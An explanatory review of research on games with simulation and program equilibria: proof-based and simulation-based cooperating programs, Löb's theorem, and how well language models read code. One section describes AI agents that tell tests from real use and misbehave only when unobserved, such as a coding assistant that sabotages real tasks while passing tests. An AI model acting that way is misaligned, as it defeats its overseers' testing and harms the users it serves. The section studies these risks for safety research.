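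Without a subsidy, the original equilibrium survives at any simulation cost of zero or more. If the column player will certainly play L, the row player learns nothing by simulating and can simply play D. The column player then has no reason to try R. But simulation also adds a worse equilibrium. At a cost of 0.1, the row player simulates half the time and otherwise plays U, while the column player plays R 95% of the time. The row player gets 0.95 and the column player gets 2.

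The simulator is therefore worse off in this game only if the simulation is subsidised or unavoidable, or if the players settle on the worse equilibrium. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, doubt that a subsidy is practical, since a player paid to simulate would be tempted to do it carelessly and keep the money. In Chicken, foresight hurts the predictor when it is unavoidable. A driver who can choose not to look can still drive straight, so the equilibrium in which the other driver swerves remains.

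An intermediate simulation cost can also be best for both players. Kovařík and colleagues combine an unfair guessing game with the joint business and let the simulated player choose which one to play. Free simulation would ruin the business, and without simulation the simulated player would choose the unfair game. In either case one player refuses to play, and both get 0. At a cost of 101, simulation is worth using to defend against the unfair game but not to steal from the business. The simulator then gets almost 100 and the simulated player gets 75.

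Deciding whether simulation helps is computationally hard in general, but it is easy when simulation takes few resources and no two payoffs are equal, because each player then randomizes between at most two actions in equilibrium. Someone designing a marketplace for AI agents could therefore often check whether simulation would help before making the agents' code available.

### When the simulated player can toss coins

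If a program has a source of randomness that outsiders can't predict, running a copy doesn't reveal what the original will do, but it can reveal the probability of each action. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues call this mixed-strategy simulation. In their example, Bob sends a robot to act for him and Alice can pay to analyse it. If the robot picks rock, paper or scissors with its own random number generator, she learns only that each has probability 1/3. If Bob chooses at random among three robots that each always make the same move, she learns which move his robot will make.

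This difference can destroy trust. Suppose cooperation now earns Alice and Bob 20 each, a theft costs Alice 100 and earns Bob 100, and analysis costs 2. If the robot cooperates with probability *p*, Alice's expected payoff from trusting it is 120*p* − 100.

Alice would be satisfied with a robot that cooperates 99% of the time instead of always, and Bob would earn more from it. He can go down to 85%, where Alice expects to gain 2 from trusting the robot, just enough to cover the cost of the analysis. Once she has paid, though, she can't recover the 2, so she will trust any robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time, and Bob can go that low. But she expects to gain nothing from trusting a robot at that limit, so she has no reason to pay for the analysis. The only equilibrium outcome is the original one, in which Alice walks out.

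Trust can survive if Alice has a safer way to deal with Bob. Suppose she can also trust him partially, and he can't tell whether her trust is full or partial. Alice's payoffs are again listed first.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Partial trust is worth 35*p* − 25 to Alice, where *p* is the probability that the robot cooperates. It beats full trust if *p* is below about 88%. Bob wants full trust, so he sets *p* at about 88%, just high enough to get it. Alice then expects to gain 5.9, which is enough to pay for the analysis.

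In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88% robot most of the time and, 8% of the time, a robot that always defects. Alice analyses the robot in 31% of encounters and otherwise trusts it partially without analysing it. She gains about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this works more generally, provided that the safer option has a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust (here 10 to 25 against 20 to 100) and that full trust is valuable enough to the simulated player.

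They also find that mixed-strategy simulation can help when the players must both trust each other and agree on one of several deals. It works better than exact prediction when privacy matters. In the joint business, for example, mixed-strategy simulation doesn't reveal a randomly generated password, so the partners can still cooperate.

This result depends on the robot being unable to tell whether Alice has trusted it partially or fully. If it could tell, Bob could program it to steal whenever she trusted it partially and to cooperate 83.3% of the time when she trusted it fully. Partial trust would then be useless to her, and full trust would again be worth nothing.

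Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation of a perfectly informed player, one that sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, never adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the original ones. The result assumes that the informed player never picks a response if another would be better for both sides. This player can respond harshly to every move except one, and on that one leave the simulator with only what it could have secured anyway, so any payoff deducted for simulating would leave the simulator worse off than if it had not simulated.

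Private randomness and seeing the other player's move are both advantages for the simulated player, but together they can remove the benefit of simulation for both players. In the first trust game, Bobble's AI also acts only after Alice has handed over her savings, but simulation helps there because it reveals the AI's exact action.

### Can an agent tell a simulation from reality?

All these results assume that the simulated player can't tell when it is being simulated, or at least can't act on this. A deterministic program must act the same way in the simulation and the real game if it receives the same input in each. But that input can be hard to reproduce, since a test environment may lack the live prices and real account balances that the agent would find in an actual deal. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that the simulated party could supply fake source code, or change the program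 after sharing it.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives a small example of how much it matters whether an agent can tell a test from reality. The agent can invest a user's money, for a payoff of 1, or steal it, for a payoff of 3. The user tests the agent once and rejects it if it steals, in which case the agent gets 0. If the agent can't tell the test from reality, it must steal with the same probability *p* in both. Its expected payoff is then (1 − *p*) × (1 + 2*p*), which peaks at 9/8 when *p* = 1/4. If it could tell the difference, it would invest in the test, steal in reality and get 3.

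*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) studies a larger case. A company tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks, rejects it if it writes insecure code even once, and otherwise uses it on 10,000 real tasks. The assistant may have goals that conflict with the company's, in which case it gains one point for every security hole in real use and nothing for secure code. If such an assistant can't distinguish tests from real tasks, its best strategy is to write insecure code on about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and creates about ten security holes if it does. If it can recognise every test, it is certain to pass and can sabotage all 10,000 real tasks.

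Partial recognition can be almost as damaging as full recognition. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, and that tests never contain this sign. The assistant's best strategy is to sabotage only those 100 or so tasks and behave well on everything else. It then passes every test, so running more tests doesn't help. With 1,000 tests, this strategy is best when more than about one real task in 1,000 contains the sign. If tests instead contain signs that they are tests, the assistant may misbehave whenever it sees none, and running more tests can then affect the chance of catching it.

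An agent facing several tests and scenarios has a harder calculation to make. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the agent as a player who forgets whether it has been in the same situation before. Finding the best strategy for such a player is NP-hard in general, and a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems. But regret matching, a family of simple methods, quickly found strategies that no small change would improve. The difficulty of the calculation is therefore not a reliable protection for a tester.

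Current language models often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. They measured how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones, and all three have since released stronger models.

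These scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked. They don't show that the models would think of the question themselves or change their behaviour, or how often a model can be certain that a task is real, which matters most in the coding example. Still, the problem has already affected testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test.

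The assumption that one player can simulate the other is most likely to hold for a simple program whose inputs the simulator can copy exactly, and much less likely to hold for a capable model in an open-ended setting.

### A simulator that can bind itself

The other central assumption is that the simulator always best-responds to what it learns. Kovařík and colleagues make this assumption to rule out empty threats, and acknowledge that it limits where their results apply.

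Whether Alice can commit in advance makes a large difference when Bob's robot can randomise. If she can't, Bob can lower its rate of cooperation to 83.3%, because he knows she will accept anything above that once she has paid for the analysis. If she could commit to analysing the robot and walking away unless it cooperated at least 95% of the time, Bob would do best to send one that cooperated exactly 95% of the time. Alice would then gain 12 after paying for the analysis, and Bob would gain 24. Her commitment has to be binding, though, because a robot that cooperated 90% of the time would still offer her an expected gain of 8, and she would be tempted to accept it.

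Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse a tester who can make such commitments. Tests expose agents with conflicting goals and make those that pass behave better in real use. With enough tests, the tester can make either effect arbitrarily strong. A tester who can't commit can still expose such agents, but only if they are at least partly unable to tell tests from real use.

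### Imperfect and mutual simulation

In practice, a simulator may also mispredict the other player. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues cite earlier economics research on games with espionage, in which a player pays for a signal that is only sometimes accurate. Language models that simulate their opponent's replies while negotiating, as in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), can base those simulations only on the conversation so far.

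Players may also simulate each other, as the programs do in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players watch a simulation of their own encounter, in which the simulated players may watch a further simulation. This is equivalent to repeating the game indefinitely with later rounds counting for less, so a single encounter can support the same cooperation as repeated play. It works only if the players can show each other that they wouldn't notice being in a simulation.

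## How can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

Two players can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, without paying for a simulation, if each sends a program to play on its behalf and the programs can read each other's code.

### Program games

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other program's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs that the ordinary game assigns to those actions. A program may use the other's code in any way. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld gives the deliberately pointless example of a program that cooperates whenever the fifth character of the other's code is an "a".

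A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so neither player can gain by changing only its own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could model smart contracts, institutions with public rules, and language models that follow their owners' prompts. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models write the programs.

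Submitting a program is a commitment, because its owner can't revise it after seeing the other program. A program can commit to a rule that depends on what the other side has committed to, whereas a driver in a game of chicken who disables the steering wheel commits to a single action.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that every equilibrium in pure strategies carries over from the ordinary game to the program game, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. But the program game also has equilibria that the ordinary game lacks.

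### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits something else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

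R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described this program in the 1980s, as did Tennenholtz in 2004. It resembles an argument from the 1960s that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so each should cooperate (recalled in Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2014). The program doesn't depend on that argument's disputed view of rationality, because it only has to compare two texts.

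A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile because it compares text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. An extra space would have the same effect, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if they match, cooperate, otherwise defect". Two owners who have never spoken are very unlikely to write identical code. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know them in advance, and they would have to accept the owner's program in return.

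Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld told Filan about an early programming tournament in which many entries searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained the words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating after a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its owner wrote it. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

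No computer can run FairBot, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch and colleagues study a version that a computer could run. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches every text of up to *k* characters, its proof budget, and cooperates if one of them proves that the other program will cooperate. With a budget of a billion characters, DupocBot would cooperate with a one-line program that always cooperates, but with a budget of ten it would defect, because the proof is longer than ten characters.

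When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if their search limits are high enough. This is hard to foresee because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. The regress seems endless, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected defection after five minutes of discussion.

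### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. In symbols, with □*P* standing for "*P* has a proof", if □*P* → *P* is provable, then so is *P*.

If a proof system could prove □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*, Löb's theorem would let it prove anything. Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove □*P* → *P* for every *P*. Löb's theorem adds that it can prove □*P* → *P* only when it can also prove *P*.

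Let *P* be the statement that both DupocBots cooperate. If *P* has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so *P* will be true. The proof system can prove this if-then statement because it follows directly from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, *P* therefore has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

The proof of the theorem shows how this avoids the regress. Applied to the two programs, and leaving aside the limit on length, it goes roughly as follows:

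1. Logic allows us to construct a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ (psi) be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they find it and do so.
4. Steps 2 and 3 establish that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is Ψ, so these steps are themselves a proof of Ψ.
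5. Since Ψ has a proof, steps 2 and 3 now imply that both programs cooperate.

The proof that the programs cooperate is finite, and the only fact it uses about them is that they cooperate once they find a proof of cooperation. A proof that followed one program's reasoning about the other's reasoning, level by level, would never end, but the programs don't need it because they accept any proof of cooperation.

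For DupocBot, the proof also has to fit within the budget. A bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees this for any large enough *k*, even if the two budgets differ. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The pair is also a program equilibrium. A player who replaces its DupocBot gets at most 3 if the new program cooperates and at most 1 if it defects, because the remaining DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

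A variant of DupocBot looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, the other program will too. Against an exact copy of itself, the two halves of this statement are the same, so the proof is trivial.

### When the proof goes the other way

The five-step argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good for the players. Critch and colleagues also describe CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If we replace "cooperate" with "defect" throughout the argument, it proves that two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. This happens even though CupodBot seems more lenient than DupocBot, since it never defects against a program that cooperates.

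Critch and colleagues argue that two human institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they open their procedures to each other, a prediction of defection can become self-fulfilling, so they should first adopt rules more like DupocBot's.

Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, for their proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet with equal budgets. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, which gives it 5 and CupodBot 0.

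FairBot and DupocBot cooperate with a program that always cooperates, so they get 3 when they could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues argue that exploiting unconditional cooperators is sensible because almost anything can be described as one. A cold virus, for example, could mutate and make its host much sicker but doesn't, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it.

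Oesterheld is less sure that a program should exploit an unconditional cooperator. Whoever wrote the unconditional cooperator may have picked it at random from a set of programs, and others in that set might cooperate only with programs that don't exploit it. A program that does exploit it could then lose more against the rest of the set than it gains.

Proof-based cooperation also has practical limits. Searching for a proof by trying every text in order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try promising proofs first, and would finish almost at once if it began with the proof above. A harder problem is that useful proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find.

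### Cooperating after a simulation

A program that can't prove anything about its opponent may still be able to run it. The obvious rule is to run the other program and copy its action. This works if the other player knows the rule and submits its program second, for the same reason it worked for a predictor who could commit to it. But if both players use the rule, each program runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever produces an action.

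Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small change. With a small probability *ε*, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, they start a chain of simulations, each with a chance *ε* of ending the chain, so it eventually ends. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that, and so on back to the start, so both players' programs cooperate every time. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which also begins by cooperating and then copies. Here the earlier rounds are simulated, so the players need to meet only once.

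The program can be exploited, because it cooperates with probability *ε* even against a program that always defects. The defector then earns 5*ε* + 1 × (1 − *ε*) = 1 + 4*ε* on average, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating as long as *ε* is below 1/2.

A program that defects only some of the time is harder to deter than one that always defects. If it defects with probability *d*, its average payoff is 3 + (3*ε* − 1)*d* − (1 − *ε*)*d*². When *ε* is above 1/3, a small enough *d* raises this above 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable against constant defection up to *ε* = 1/2, but against every program only up to *ε* = 1/3.

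| *ε* | Constant defector earns | Most that any program can earn | Average number of simulations when two copies meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 1.04 | 3 | 99 |
| **0.1** | 1.4 | 3 | 9 |
| **1/3** | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| **1/2** | 3 | 3.125 | 1 |

The limit on *ε* depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) sets the temptation payoff at 4 instead of 5, which makes cooperation stable for *ε* up to 2/3.

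A smaller *ε* reduces what a defector gains but lengthens the chain of simulations. Filan objects that most of this computation is wasted because the programs keep repeating the same step. Oesterheld answers that software could recognise the pattern and skip to the result.

Oesterheld's 2022 note also shows that the simulating program and DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though they work differently. The simulating program either cooperates or copies DupocBot, so it is certain to cooperate if DupocBot does. Löb's theorem therefore applies, much as it does between two DupocBots. The program that cooperates only with exact copies defects against both. Owners who write their programs separately don't have to choose the same method, as long as each program responds to behaviour instead of text.

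### Which outcomes can programs sustain?

Programs can sustain other outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved, in what game theorists call a folk theorem, that a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it with some combination of strategies and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can still earn when the others do their best to hold its payoff down.

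The proof uses programs that compare the other players' programs with the agreed ones. If they all match, each program plays its part in the chosen outcome. Otherwise, it punishes any player who submitted a different program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is defection and the minimax payoff is 1.

| A cooperates | B cooperates | A gets | B gets | Possible in a program equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
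| Always | Always | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Always | 60% of the time | 1.8 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Always | One time in three | 1 | 4.33 | Yes, just |
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Always | Never | 0 | 5 | No |

In the second row, A accepts B's occasional defection because B's program would always defect against any other program A could submit. B can get at most 4.33, which was also the maximum for blackmail and extortion in the repeated game.

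Simulation-based programs can't always reach the same outcomes. With three or more players, Oesterheld's original program may never stop. If each program simulates two others, and each of those simulates two more, new simulations start faster than old ones end whenever *ε* is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues' programs avoid this by first drawing a random number that fixes how many earlier rounds to simulate. They then control the random numbers given to the programs they simulate, so that each of those has fewer rounds left to simulate.

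Cooper and colleagues prove that if all the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers, this method can reach every outcome in the folk theorem except those that leave some player with no more than its minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, there are some outcomes that no simulation-based program can reach.

In one example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who alone defects gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. It can randomise so that each of the other programs detects the defection at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other. Often only one of them hires a lawyer, and the defector gets 14. The defector averages 10.75 if the others respond with lawyers and about 10.66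 if they respond by defecting. Both averages are higher than the 10 it would get by cooperating, so cooperation breaks down. With shared random numbers, the two honest pirates could detect the defection together and both hire lawyers.

Running a program more than once can help detect occasional cheating. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, an investor can keep $3 or send it to a recipient, who receives double. The recipient's program then either keeps all $6 (greedy) or returns $4 (fair). Suppose the investor's program runs the recipient's program once and sends the money if the result is fair. The recipient does best by being greedy a quarter of the time, which earns it $2.25 on average instead of the $2 it would get by always being fair. If the investor's program instead runs the recipient's program twice, independently, and requires both results to be fair, the recipient can't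 earn more than $2 on average, however often it is greedy.

### Many equilibria and no rule for choosing one

The folk theorem gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two owners who want to cooperate may both think of mutual cooperation, which is the only kind of cooperation FairBot has to look for. But other games have several good outcomes that favour different players. Barasz and colleagues note that programs built like FairBot turn such games into bargaining problems without resolving them.

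In Chicken, the minimax payoff is −1, so the program equilibria include both drivers swerving and either driver daring while the other swerves. Suppose each owner wants to be the one who dares and submits a program that always dares, expecting the other owner to anticipate this and submit a program that swerves. Both programs dare and each owner gets −10, even though each program could read the other's code perfectly. The owners could avoid this by agreeing on a pair of programs beforehand, but they would then have to bargain over which pair.

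## What changes when one program can read or prove more than the other?

Two programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because each responds to what the other will do. Some of these cooperative equilibria disappear if only one program can read, or if both can read but one can prove much less about the other.

### When only one program can read

Suppose player 1's program receives player 2's source code as input, while player 2's program receives nothing. Player 1 could submit a program that matches the action it predicts from player 2's code. Player 2 would then do best to submit a program that cooperates, which would get 3 instead of 1. But player 1 could do better by submitting a program that always defects. Player 2's program can't read player 1's, so it would still cooperate, and player 1 would get 5. Player 2 can work this out, so they submit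 a program that defects. The only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection, just as it would be if neither program could read the other.

Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a player can make its program take any action without changing what the other program observes, then in every equilibrium in pure strategies, that player's action is a best response to the other's action. A player whose program reads the other's code while its own stays hidden is always in this position, so one-way reading supports only outcomes in which that player cannot gain by changing only its own action.

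The trust game between Alice and Bobble has such an outcome, because Alice's best response to an AI that cooperates is to trust it. If her program can read the AI's code for free, it can trust the AI exactly when the AI will cooperate, so Bobble does best by submitting a cooperative one. Bobble doesn't need to read Alice's program. If only the AI could read, it would steal whenever her program trusted it, so she would walk out. The table shows when cooperation can be an equilibrium if the programs don't randomise.

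| Who can read the other's program | Prisoner's Dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| Only player 1 (Alice) | No | Yes |
| Only player 2 (the AI) | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

A stronger reasoner's ability to read a weaker one builds trust if the weaker one is the player who might cheat, but if the stronger one might cheat, the weaker one has to be able to read the stronger. In Chicken, both drivers swerve in equilibrium only if each can read the other, because the best response to a driver who swerves is to dare.

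### Unequal proof budgets

Programs with full access to each other's code can still differ in how much they can prove. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, within its proof budget, that the other program will cooperate. Suppose two DupocBots meet, and the weaker one's budget is too small for it to find the proof. It defects. The stronger one then can't prove that the weaker one will cooperate, because that is false and a sound proof system doesn't prove false statements, so it defects too. Each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Raising only the stronger program's budget doesn't help, because the weaker one still defects.

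The bounded version of Löb's theorem by Critch and colleagues applies above some threshold for *k* if the programs act on any proof of up to *f*(*k*) characters, where *f*(*k*) grows faster than the logarithm of *k*. The logarithm appears because a proof about these programs has to include their budget, and writing the number *k* takes about log *k* characters. DupocBot meets this condition easily, since its *f*(*k*) is *k* itself, and a budget of a billion takes only 30 binary digits to write. The theorem doesn't specify the threshold, and Critch and colleagues list calculating actual proof lengths as an open problem.

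In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, programs with unequal budgets cooperate whenever both budgets exceed a common threshold, however much larger one is than the other. Each program also needs an extra allowance that grows with the length of the other's code. For code of *ℓ* characters, 7*ℓ*² characters is more than enough under the paper's assumptions about efficient proof systems. That is seven million characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters, and 700 million for one of 10,000. A stronger player therefore has a reason to submit a short program if it wants a weaker one to verify its cooperation.

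Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, as long as both systems contain a common core in which Löb's argument works. The FairBots don't need anything the stronger system can prove beyond that core.

When a program's budget is too short to find a proof, the result depends on its default move. A program that defects by default misses chances to cooperate, while one that cooperates by default can be exploited. Critch and colleagues consider CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that the other program will defect, against a program that always defects. With a budget of ten characters, CupodBot can't fit the proof, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof, defects and gets 1. DupocBot, which defects by default, would get 1 with either budget.

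### When a larger budget hurts its owner

Two CupodBots with the same large budget defect against each other and get 1 each. If one of them has a tiny budget instead, it finds no proof that the other defects, so it cooperates. The other then has no defection to prove, so it cooperates too, and both get 3.

When DupocBot meets CupodBot with an equal budget, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this but did not prove it, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a proof system whose only axiom about the two actions is that one is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Their Lean version of the theory is about 159,000 lines long, and language models wrote most of it over about two months.

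The outcome can change if the budgets are very different. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so a program with a tiny budget never finds a proof and always takes its default action. A program with a large budget can prove that the other program will do this. The table gives DupocBot's payoff first.

| | CupodBot has a tiny budget | CupodBot has a large budget |
|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot has a tiny budget** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
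| **DupocBot has a large budget** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |

Against a CupodBot with a tiny budget, DupocBot gets 5 if its own budget is also tiny, but only 3 if it is large. The larger budget lets it prove that CupodBot will cooperate, and DupocBot cooperates when it finds such a proof. When DupocBot's budget is large, CupodBot also does worse with a larger budget, getting 0 instead of 3. If the owners could choose their programs' budgets, DupocBot's owner would want the budgets to match and CupodBot's owner would want them to differ, as in Matching Pennies.

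### Exploiting programs that cannot retaliate

A DupocBot with a large budget cooperates with a tiny-budget CupodBot, even though CupodBot's budget is too small to carry out its threat to punish defection. To cooperate, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a constant defector. The tiny-budget CupodBot would cooperate even with a constant defector, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5.

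PrudentBot needs this second test. Barasz and colleagues prove that a proof-based program that considers only how the other program would treat it can't both cooperate with FairBot and exploit an unconditional cooperator. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, so checking only how the other program would treat it gives the same result for FairBot and the unconditional cooperator.

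The second test is also harder than the first. FairBot defects against a constant defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. To prove that the search fails, PrudentBot has to show that the proof system doesn't prove a falsehood, and no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. Barasz and colleagues therefore give PrudentBot a stronger proof system for this test.

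Duclaux and colleagues note that for programs with limited budgets, the only substitute for a stronger system is a larger budget. Proving that a search of *k* characters fails can take more than *k* characters. For example, a program might search for a proof that it will defect, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. The search therefore fails and the program defects. A proof of that failure would also prove that the program defects, so if it fitted within *k* characters, the search would have found it.

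Whether PrudentBot cooperates with a DupocBot that has the same budget, or with a copy of itself, therefore depends on an unsolved problem about the length of such proofs. If the proof doesn't fit within the budget, both programs defect and each gets 1. So PrudentBot's approach may suit a program that can prove more than its opponents can.

### When it pays to be easy to read

DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, so a program that would punish defection benefits from being easy to read. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot doesn't reward "spaghetti code" it can't analyse, even if that code would have cooperated. In Chicken, a program that always dares also benefits when its opponent can read it.

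Being readable harms an unconditional cooperator that meets PrudentBot, and any program that doesn't randomise in a zero-sum game. No proof-based program is safe from every program that can read it. Barasz and colleagues show that if two proof-based programs ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their TrollBot cooperates only with programs that would provably cooperate with a constant defector. It therefore defects against programs that defect against a constant defector, which is the behaviour PrudentBot requires before it cooperates.

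### Partial transparency

An agent may lack another agent's code but still know something about its program, such as which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. Each player has its own transparency map, a rule that determines how informative its list is. An adapted DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level. Unlike the original, it can lose to a defector, because the list may be misleading.

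Duclaux and colleagues tested this using eight programs that played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes. At each level of transparency, they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, with lists based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 14%, or 7% with lists based on code similarity. Programs that required certainty before cooperating needed full transparency. With full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but no simulated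 population ended there. DupocBot was part of every fully cooperative equilibrium.

These experiments don't test unequal transparency, since both players always had the same map. The theorem about undetectable changes covers the extreme case. For less extreme cases, suppose the weaker reader recognises a defecting program with probability *p* and defects against it, but otherwise cooperates. The stronger player then gets 5 − 4*p* on average by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so cooperation is stable only if *p* is at least 1/2, regardless of how well the stronger player can read.

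The requirement is stricter if the weaker reader also mistakes cooperators for defectors. If it identifies both types with accuracy *a*, a cooperator gets 3*a* on average and a defector gets 5 − 4*a*. The reader must therefore be right at least 5/7 of the time, or about 71%, for cooperating to do at least as well as defecting.

### Can stronger language models read code better?

Proof search is impractical for most real programs, but language models can read code and predict roughly what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested twelve models on 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. In one condition, the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table gives the accuracy of six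 of the models when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Original code | Obfuscated code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |

Larger models in the same family read code better, and obfuscation widened the gap. It lowered GPT-4.1 Nano's score by 13 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by only about one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the average effect of obfuscation as minor, but when players differ in reading ability, the difference between models matters more than the average. A stronger player could obscure its code enough to confuse a weaker player and still read the weaker player's code, even if that code were obscured in the same way.

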